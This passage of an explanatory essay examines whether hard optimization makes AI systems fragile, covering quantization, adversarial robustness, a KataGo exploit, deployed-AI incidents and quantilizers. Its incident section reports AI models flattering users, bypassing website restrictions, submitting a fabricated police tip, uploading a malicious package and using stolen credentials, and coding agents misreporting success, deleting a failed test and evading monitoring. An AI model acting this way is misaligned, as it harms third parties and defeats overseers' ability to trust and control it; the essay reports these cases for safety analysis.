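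Fine-tuning is less random than noise, and developers can adjust its settings to disturb the model less. When Springer and colleagues chose the best fine-tuning settings for each small model, longer pretraining still eventually worsened performance on general text for four of six tasks, but it worsened performance on the new task itself for only two. They did not find overtraining in a model with 7 billion weights, also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The larger model may not have reached the point where overtraining begins, because it was trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

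### Storing weights with fewer digits

*Quantization* disturbs every weight at once. Developers usually train with 16 bits per weight, which allow 65,536 values, but many people run the finished model with 4 bits, which allow only 16. This makes the model smaller and often faster, but it introduces rounding errors.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained over 465 small models and measured how much quantization increased their error. They fitted the increase with the formula

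$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{a}}{N^{b}}\,e^{-P/g},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of weights, $P$ the number of bits kept, and the other letters are positive constants. The damage grows with training data, shrinks with model size, and rises exponentially as the number of bits falls. Because $a$ and $b$ were similar, it depends roughly on the number of tokens per weight. The formula implies that beyond some amount of data, further pretraining makes the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so the same rounding destroys more of it.

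*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) made the evidence above that optimization removes margin less clear by varying another setting, the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower the learning rate late in training. One common schedule lowers it gradually along a cosine curve, while another keeps it constant for most of training and then lowers it quickly.

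Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced Kumar and colleagues' result with the cosine schedule. With the constant schedule, quantization damage grew more slowly as data increased in a model with 70 million weights, and did not grow at all in one with 160 million. They also examined SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights. Its quantization damage stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when its developers lowered the learning rate. The amount of data therefore matters much less than the original formula suggested, at least under some schedules.

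### Why the learning rate matters

Training moves a model downhill on a landscape whose height is the model's error. Near the bottom of a valley, the error is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the lowest point and $\kappa$ is the *sharpness* of the valley. A basic training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $x$ to $(1 - \eta\kappa)\,x$. If $\kappa$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle there. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lets training settle in valleys ten times as sharp.

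The same curve determines the margin, which is how far the weights can move before the model loses a given amount of performance. Moving the weights a distance $r$ from the bottom of the valley raises the error by $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa r^2$, so making the valley four times as sharp halves the margin. A high learning rate therefore preserves margin even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) looked for this effect in five language models. In SmolLM3 and Apertus (an open model with 8 billion weights), sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion weights.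 The calculation above also describes a simpler training method than the ones developers use for language models.

A more direct test is to leave out the reduction in learning rate. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights using several learning-rate schedules. Before fine-tuning, the larger model with a constant rate averaged 0.8 points below the best falling-rate model of its size. After fine-tuning, it averaged 1.1 points above the best falling-rate model. The smaller model went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 ahead, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

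The learning-rate results weaken the claim that more data causes fragility, but they don't rule out optimization as a cause. Developers lower the learning rate because it improves the pretraining score, so the model moves closest to the optimum at this stage. In SmolLM3, the margin shrank as the score improved, as the third premise predicts. The final learning rate also doesn't explain all of the fragility. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all of their small models, and the models trained longer were still more sensitive, although they had also spent more steps at low rates.

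The trade-off also depends on how the model is trained. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared two peak learning rates that gave almost the same nominal score, and the higher one left the model less sensitive to quantization. They also averaged the weights from several points in a run with a constant learning rate. The averaged model was worse than models trained with a decaying learning rate at full precision, but better than all of them at 3 bits per weight.

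### Training a model to tolerate changes

If the objective includes changes to the weights, a stronger optimizer should protect against them. *Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) puts this into practice. Ordinary training minimizes the error $L(\theta)$ of the weights $\theta$, while SAM solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon).$$

Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights that still work after the worst change $\epsilon$ of size at most $\rho$, much as H-infinity control designs for the worst disturbance. In practice, each training step first moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the error fastest, then computes the correction at that point. This roughly doubles the computation.

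Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried SAM on models with 60 million weights. After fine-tuning on computer code, an ordinary model's error on general text rose by 0.5, while the error of a SAM model that had learned the code equally well rose by 0.1. To check whether SAM worked merely by slowing training, they also compared models with equal pretraining scores, and the SAM models still lost less performance. On several tasks, ordinary models became more fragile as their pretraining score improved past a certain point, while the SAM models' performance after fine-tuning kept improving.

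They then applied SAM to a billion-weight model, but only for the final 50 billion tokens of training, after an initial 4 trillion. Its base score was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for a model given ordinary training throughout. It lost 40% less performance than that model when reduced to 4 bits, and 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics, but SAM did not reduce the loss from fine-tuning on a collection of music data. Watts and colleagues don't know which properties of a dataset determine whether SAM helps.

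These experiments are good evidence for the rival hypothesis because they hold the nominal score fixed and change which disturbances the objective accounts for. SAM trains models against small weight changes in the direction that raises the error fastest, but those models also tolerated rounding, random noise and most kinds of fine-tuning better.

Pretraining can also make models more tolerant of rounding. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compares pretrained models with models that have random weights. Rounding causes almost the same error within each layer of both, but the error grows more slowly as it passes through the pretrained model, because the new error at each layer tends to oppose the error from earlier layers. The comparison includes only untrained and fully trained models, so it doesn't rule out that a model gains this tolerance early in training and becomes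 more sensitive later.

### Accuracy and altered inputs

Small changes to inputs can cause much larger failures than those in the fine-tuning experiments. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail, and in images the change may be invisible to people. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which high accuracy makes such failures unavoidable.

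In one version of the problem, a program has to decide whether an example belongs to class $+1$ or $-1$. One strong clue equals the correct class 90% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. There are also 100 weak clues, each equal to 0.3 times the correct class plus independent random noise with variance 1. A single weak clue is right only about 62% of the time, but the average of all 100 is right 99.9% of the time, so training for accuracy favours the weak clues.

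An attacker who can change every clue by up to 0.6 can turn the average weak clue for one class into the average for the other. A program that relies on the weak clues is then right only 0.1% of the time. A program that uses only the strong clue is still right 90% of the time, because a change of 0.6 can't turn $+1$ into $-1$. Tsipras and colleagues proved a general limit. In this example, it means that any program with an error rate of $\delta$ on ordinary examples can be right at most $9\delta$ of the time under attack. A program that is right 99% of the time on ordinary examples can therefore be right at most 9% of the time under attack, however it was trained.

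The proof assumes an attacker who can make one class look like the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on several standard image datasets and found that images with different labels were more than twice as far apart as a typical attack can move an image. If classes are that far apart, a classifier that labels each image by its nearest class is perfectly accurate, and no attack within that limit can change its answers.

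Training won't necessarily find a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even where one exists. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an image classifier from 2022 with unusually strong guarantees against small changes to an image. It labelled 84% of unaltered images correctly, a level ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier, while the best ordinary classifier reached 91%. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to training methods that produce classifiers that aren't smooth enough, or that work well on training images but not on new ones. On their account, better methods should shrink the gap. The result by Tsipras and colleagues applies only if a problem's most useful clues are ones an attacker can reverse.

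### Spare parameters and larger models

Robustness may also require a larger model than accuracy does. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied models that fit noisy training labels more closely than the noise should allow, which means that they have partly memorized the examples. A model is smooth if a small change in its input can only cause a small change in its output. Let $L$ be the largest change in output per unit of change in input. For $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each and a model with $p$ parameters, they proved that, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

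$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A model needs about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ examples, but about $nd$ to fit them smoothly, where $d$ is the number of values in each example. For 50,000 small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 50,000 parameters for any fit and about 150 million for a smooth one. A model with 1.5 million parameters could fit every image, but $L$ would be at least about 10, so some small change to an input could have a large effect.

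The extra parameters are slack because they don't improve a score that measures only the fit. The theorem shows that a smooth fit requires spare parameters, but it doesn't guarantee that a model with spare parameters will be smooth. It assumes noisy labels, bounded parameters and data that satisfy a technical condition on how they spread out. It also doesn't apply directly to large language models, which are often trained on most of their text only once and don't fit it so closely.

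Experiments give mixed results on whether larger models are more robust. Among models trained on the same amount of data, quantization degraded Kumar and colleagues' larger models less than their smaller ones. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues (2025) tested language models of many sizes on classification tasks, using text written to mislead them. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Larger models needed fewer examples of attacks to learn to resist them, but more computation to get the same benefit. Giving the attacker more computing power steadily raised the success rate, even against models that had trained on attacks.

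These studies vary model size rather than optimization strength. A larger model can usually reach a better score, but it also has more spare parameters, so comparing models by size mixes two influences that may work in opposite directions.

### Beating a Go program

KataGo, an open Go program that plays better than the best humans, learned largely by playing against itself. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that researchers trained a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo, and that it won 97% of its games. This happened even though Go ought to favour robustness, since Go programs are built to beat opponents who are trying to make them fail.

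The attacking program won by steering games into unusual positions that KataGo badly misjudged, not by being a better Go player. The same strategy also worked against two other strong programs, so the weakness was not just an accident of one training run. Researchers at DeepMind separately beat their own copy of AlphaZero, another program that learned by playing itself.

KataGo had the correct objective, winning, but its nominal conditions rarely included these positions, because an opponent that plays like KataGo rarely produces them. Its record against ordinary opponents therefore did not reveal this weakness. The 97% loss rate is clear evidence of hidden fragility in a highly optimized system, but it does not show that training KataGo harder made it easier to beat, since a less trained program might have had the same weakness.

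The experiments did vary one kind of optimization by changing how long KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move. A longer search usually finds a better move, and it also made KataGo harder to exploit. Stronger optimization therefore added some protection in this case, but the attack still worked when KataGo made up to 10 million search steps, far more than it needs to play above human level.

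*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training one version of KataGo on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, putting another through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and building a program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained specifically against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original one. Adding known disturbances to training evidently protected the programs against specific examples better than against the underlying weakness.

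### A proposed limit for robots

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) proposes a mathematical limit for models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. These models can be very fragile. The paper cites a finding that OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights, completes about 95% of a set of simulated tasks but fewer than 5% when an attacker changes each pixel's brightness by at most 16 steps out of 255.

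The limit uses *mutual information*, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Let $X$ be the original image and $\tilde{X}$ the attacked one, and let $A$ and $\tilde{A}$ be the robot's actions in response to them. $A^*$ is the action an expert would take, and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the image. Tai proves that

$$\underbrace{I(A^*; A)}_{\text{capability}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(A; \tilde{A}) - I(A; \delta)}_{\text{robustness}} \;\le\; H(A^*) + I(X; \tilde{X}),$$

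where $H(A^*)$ is the entropy of the expert's actions.

The proof adds two limits. The robot's action can't contain more information about the expert's action than the expert's action itself does, so capability is at most $H(A^*)$. The two robot actions depend on the two images, so they can't share more information than the images do, and robustness is at most $I(X;\tilde{X})$.

Tai concludes that any change to a model's design must trade capability against robustness, but the proof does not support this because it only adds a limit on one to a limit on the other. Similarly, a student who can score at most 100 in mathematics and 100 in history can total at most 200, but a better mark in mathematics does not force a worse one in history. One of Tai's own examples reaches both limits at once. The combined limit is also far above what a real model achieves. For OpenVLA at a typical attack strength,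 the limit is about 3,900 units and the model reaches about 8. A tighter version for the model's own image-processing network still allows about 114 units on one group of tasks, where the model reaches 9.

The definition of robustness is also a problem, because it measures whether the action under attack can be predicted from the original action, not whether it is still correct. Suppose adding one fixed pattern to every image makes a robot turn left whenever it should turn right, and right whenever it should turn left. Each action can be predicted perfectly from the other, and nothing is subtracted because a fixed pattern carries no information, so the robot gets the highest possible robustness score while always turning the wrong way. The subtracted term can also make the score too low. If an attacker tailors the change so closely to each image that the robot's original action can be predicted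 from the change, the score is zero even when the attack fails and the robot acts correctly.

When Tai strengthened the attack from 2 brightness steps to 16 on one group of tasks, OpenVLA's robustness score rose from 1.26 to 1.46, even though its successes fell from five out of six attempts to none. At 8 steps, a version trained to resist attacks scored 0.16, compared with 1.37 for the ordinary model. Tai gives no success rate for the trained version, so it is unclear whether the training failed or the score didn't reflect its benefit.

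## Failures observed in deployed AI systems

Failures in deployed AI systems are good evidence that unusual conditions occur, but poor evidence about why the systems failed. Researchers in a laboratory can disturb a trained model while holding everything else fixed, whereas a company that updates a product usually changes several things at once, and outsiders rarely learn how much training each version received.

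To show that harder optimization creates fragility, a record would have to cover the same system before and after its developers optimized it harder. The later version would have to score higher but behave worse under conditions that the score did not cover. A single failure is much weaker evidence, because a less optimized version might have failed too.

A model's safety score can also rise while the model becomes less safe in conditions the tests leave out. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests somebody built.

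### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version showed *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

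OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, gives more detail about the training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to memory and how recent the data were, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

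OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while two added signals each score the honest answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9.

| Reward mix | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Honest answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
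| 80% primary, 20% one added signal | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 60% primary, 20% each added signal | 0.68 | 0.72 | −0.04 |

With only one added signal, the honest answer still scores highest, so a developer who tests each change separately sees nothing wrong. But the honest answer's lead, which is its margin against further changes to the reward, has fallen by more than half, and the next change eliminates it. OpenAI likewise reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

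The update's scores on OpenAI's standard test questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

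OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good numbers. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trials were weaker evidence than they appeared, because they count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had just added those ratings to the reward. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better.

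This case comes closest to the claim because it compares two versions of one system, and behaviour got worse in a way that the favourable measurements did not capture. Use had also shifted. OpenAI said that people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and flattery can do particular harm in that setting.

The update changed the objective without clearly increasing optimization strength. In the example, harder training makes honest answers more common with the 80% mix and flattery more common with the 60% mix. One could describe the update as harder optimization of user approval, since approval counted for more, but the reward already included the signal that protected users, and giving that signal more weight would have made the same training reduce flattery. The case therefore fits the rival hypothesis better than the claim that optimization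 itself is to blame.

OpenAI also called its explanation of the cause an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would have tested that explanation, and comparing versions from different points in the same training run would have tested the effect of optimization strength. Neither account reports either experiment.

### Waymo's crash record and a closed freeway

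Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. By the company's own analysis, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But in November 2026, several drove into a construction closure on a freeway.

A very good record in ordinary traffic and a strange failure in an unusual situation match the pattern that Carlson and Doyle predicted for optimized systems. Such a weakness could also have little effect on the crash figure. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 82% fewer crashes than human drivers on roads without closures. If one mile in 100,000 runs through a closure, and the cars crash there 1,000 times as often as elsewhere, total crashes rise by about 1% and the advantage shrinks to 81.8%. A car that drove into a closure without hitting anything would not change the figure.

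But the comparison is between Waymo's cars and people, and people are not a less optimized version of Waymo's software. To show that optimization caused the failure, an engineer would have to run earlier and later versions through the same closures and find that the later ones did worse. It is just as possible that every version handled closures badly, and that the problem became apparent because the cars had started using freeways. Missing information about the closure, or too few examples of closures in training, would also explain the failure without any trade-off. Roadworks are also a familiar hazard that designers could have foreseen.

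The fact that several cars made the mistake is more informative. Human drivers differ, so one driver's misjudgment doesn't mean the next will repeat it, but cars with the same software are likely to misread a scene in the same way. Helbing and Balietti's point about heterogeneity applies here, although the cars lack variety because they all run copies of one program, which would be true however hard Waymo had trained it.

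### Working around restrictions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind an access token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on Claude's page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

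*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic has since restricted some types of internet access for its models during testing.

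In most of the cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Training pressure could produce this habit. If finishing a task earns a reward of 1 and stopping earns 0, a workaround that succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.3 on average, so reinforcement learning will favour it. A penalty for bypassing the restriction would reverse this if it averaged more than 0.3. The experiments in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks show that a loophole in training can affect behaviour elsewhere.

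A list of incidents can't show that this is what happened. It doesn't compare models that differ only in how long they trained, and a tendency to keep trying that didn't come from training would look the same from outside. The report does show that Claude's willingness to stop was unreliable in situations its developers cared about.

Anthropic investigated whether training had caused a separate, more serious set of incidents, which it described in September 2026. Four Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security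 company's database.

Anthropic identified two problems, recklessness and biased reasoning. The bias consisted of explaining away evidence that the internet was real. Investigators found examples of biased reasoning in reinforcement learning records, but it did not become more frequent during training, and they could not find a single root cause. When they added more training tasks aimed at good conduct, biased reasoning fell on a separate test. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

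These results are evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning steadily makes a model behave worse, and they suggest that the content of training matters. They are not decisive, because a flat rate during reinforcement learning could mean that the model had already learned the habit earlier in training, and recklessness might change differently over training than biased reasoning does. The newer models also differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, and Anthropic is wary of generalizing from a simulation.

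The incidents are better evidence of hidden fragility. Anthropic's checks before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included an exercise that was impossible to solve within the permitted area and that also mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A misconfigured network then exposed models that had looked acceptable in other tests to that combination.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) states that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the year's incidents. They may suspect that training pressure contributed to the incidents, but slower training also gives engineers time to repair tests and monitoring. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. If it has, better scores on those tests would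 be weak evidence of how models behave elsewhere.

### Low harm and unknown margins

None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of one was low, partly because severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misbehaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR, an organization that evaluates AI risks, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

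Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

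If a model does no serious harm because it is not capable enough, its good record does not establish a safety margin or show how it would behave with greater abilities. Stein's simulated X-29 followed small commands but diverged after a slightly larger one, so a log of gentle flights would not have shown the limit. Anthropic lists a similar concern among its report's limitations, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

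Even for a model that stays the same, a clean record rules out less than one might think. If each use has a probability $p$ of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent uses is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

If each use has a $p = 0.3\%$ chance of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 uses is about 5%. A thousand harmless uses are therefore only fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, and at that rate a million uses would cause about 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that later uses resemble earlier ones, which is no longer true after an unexpected disturbance.

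METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer sets such a threshold below the level it considers dangerous, so a model can reduce the safety margin before any harm occurs.

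Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. They judged the evidence insufficient but did not find that the models were dangerous.

### Which failures become known

People publish accounts of AI failures, but not of the many times a car slowed correctly for roadworks or an update didn't make a chatbot flatter its users. Counting incidents therefore makes AI systems look more fragile than they are, and it can make the most optimized ones look worst if they are also the most used. Suppose an older system fails once in 10,000 uses and is used a million times, while a newer one fails once in 100,000 uses and is used 100 million times. The older system produces 100 failures and the newer one 1,000, even though the newer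 one is ten times as reliable.

Some failures also go unnoticed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It later discovered a fourth in records that the search had missed, then scanned about 481 million records without finding another of similar severity. A useful failure rate would count only the occasions on which the failure was possible, rather than all 481 million records, because a model without internet access could not have attacked a real website.

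Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software, drawn from a public dataset and from the research organization Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. At these rates, most users would rarely see such a failure, but the failures would matter to a company that runs thousands of sessions a day. Because the rates come from a single period, they cannot show whether harder training made these failures more or less common.

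AI systems can also behave more safely in deployment than in testing. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, which therefore understated their safety, at least for the kinds of decision studied. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. Hidden fragility would produce the opposite gap, with good test scores and worse behaviour in deployment.

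## Ways to keep slack in AI systems and what they cost

A record of running without failures is weak evidence that an AI system has a safety margin, so developers who want one have to build it in. This usually lowers the system's score on its objective, and the loss depends on how much slack they keep and how they keep it.

### How much slack to keep

Moving slightly away from a smooth optimum lowers the score very little. If the score is $100 - 2x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the best setting, moving 0.1 away lowers the score by 0.02 points. The loss is larger when the optimum is set by a hard limit, such as a factory's maximum capacity. If the score is $100 - 2x$ and $x$ can't go below zero, the same move lowers the score by 0.2 points.

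Suppose each unit of slack prevents expected harm worth 0.4 points. On the smooth curve, the best choice maximizes $0.4x - 2x^2$, which gives $x = 0.1$. That much slack prevents 0.04 points of harm and gives up 0.02. A designer at a smooth optimum should back off a little whenever slack prevents harm in proportion to its size, much as engineers back off from the peak yield in Carlson and Doyle's account. At the hard limit, each unit gives up 2 points, so even the first unit is worth keeping only if it prevents more than 2 points of harm. Here it prevents only 0.4, so the designer should keep no slack.

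Designers who know how often disturbances of each size occur can calculate the right amount. In an aircraft schedule, let each minute of slack $\omega$ cost $c$, and let each minute of delay that reaches the next flight cost $h$. If the aircraft arrives $\xi$ minutes late, one more minute of slack costs $c$ and saves $h$ only when $\xi$ exceeds $\omega$. The planner should keep adding minutes until

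$$P(\xi > \omega) = \frac{c}{h}.$$

If a minute of delay is ten times as bad as a minute of slack, the planner should add slack until only 10% of delays exceed it. With exponentially distributed delays averaging 15 minutes, that takes 35 minutes of slack. It takes 32 with a heavy-tailed distribution that has the same average, $P(\xi > \omega) = (1 + \omega/15)^{-2}$, where $\xi$ is the delay and $\omega$ is the slack. But if a minute of delay is 100 times as bad, the planner needs 69 minutes in the exponential case and 135 in the heavy-tailed one. A planner can therefore size slack against moderate harm with a rough idea of the disturbances, but for severe harm needs to know the tail of the distribution, which is the hardest part to measure.

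*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) gave its name to the score that a designer sacrifices for protection. Its method lets the designer choose how many uncertain quantities may take their worst values at once. In one example, a planner chooses among 200 items for a load of limited weight, and each item may weigh up to 10% more or less than estimated. Guarding against every item being too heavy at once reduces the load's value by 5.5%, while guarding against about 37 of them reduces it by only 1.54% and keeps the chance of an overload to at most 0.57%.

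A little slack is enough protection in this example because independent errors mostly cancel. If one faulty scale had underestimated every weight by 10%, the load planned with slack for 37 errors would be too heavy. Copies of one AI model can all make the same mistake, so a developer who assumes the copies' errors are independent will keep too little slack.

### Quantilizers

These calculations require a list of possible disturbances, which AI developers often don't have. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method that limits harm without such a list. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a system that always takes the highest-scoring action.

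A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ that its designers trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks an action from it at random. With $q = 0.01$, it picks from the highest-scoring 1% of what the person might have done.

No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$, because the quantilizer only removes actions and scales up the rest. If $Q(a)$ is its probability of choosing action $a$, and $c(a)$ is the harm that action does, which is zero or more, then

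$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]}{q}.$$

If the expected harm under the base distribution is $10^{-6}$ and $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $10^{-4}$. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful. An ordinary maximizer has no such limit, because it may choose a disastrous action every time.

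According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A strategy that made any action more than $1/q$ times as likely would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action. The highest expected score therefore comes from giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the $1/q$ cap allows.

A smaller $q$ raises the score at a falling rate, while the bound on harm grows in proportion to $1/q$. This table assumes that scores under the base distribution are normally distributed and that its expected harm is $10^{-6}$:

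| $q$ | Average score, in standard deviations above the base average | Highest possible expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 0.01 |

Reducing $q$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the score by 0.70 standard deviations and may add 0.0009 to expected harm. If that harm is the probability of a disaster, the change is clearly worthwhile only if the disaster is less bad than losing about 780 standard deviations of score. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar limit, because choosing the best of 100 answers can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely.

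*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea in a small simulated grid. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, while one corrupted tile appeared to give 1 but gave 0. A standard learning program settled on the corrupted tile. A quantilizing program got about the same observed reward but far more true reward, though with more variation. With four goal tiles, for example, choosing at random among the five best-looking tiles gives an average true reward of 0.72, compared with 0 for always choosing the corrupted tile.

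Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and deliberately poor proxies. In one task, the goal was for a one-legged robot to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so maximizing the proxy made the robot fall over. Quantilizers did better than proxy maximizers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. These results support using a quantilizer instead of a maximizer, but give less reason to prefer a quantilizer to a good imitator.

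### Repeated decisions and untrusted distributions

The bound applies to one decision. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions and the harms add up, a base harm of $10^{-6}$ per decision becomes 0.001 in total, and the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ can raise that to 0.1. The ratio is still 100, but the total may no longer be acceptable.

The limit can fail completely when harm depends on a combination of decisions. Suppose an AI makes 20 choices, each between two options that are equally likely under the base distribution. One option in each pair scores higher, and harm occurs only if the AI takes the higher-scoring option every time. Under the base distribution, this happens about once in a million runs. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ that treats each choice separately always takes the higher-scoring option, so harm is certain, even though the quantilizer at most doubles the probability of any single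 option.

Applying the same quantilizer to whole 20-step plans would keep the risk to about two in a million, but the AI would take the higher-scoring option only 11.8 times on average, instead of 20, losing most of the benefit. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient way to quantilize step-by-step decisions, but it assumes the harm from each step is independent of the others, which excludes this kind of combined harm.

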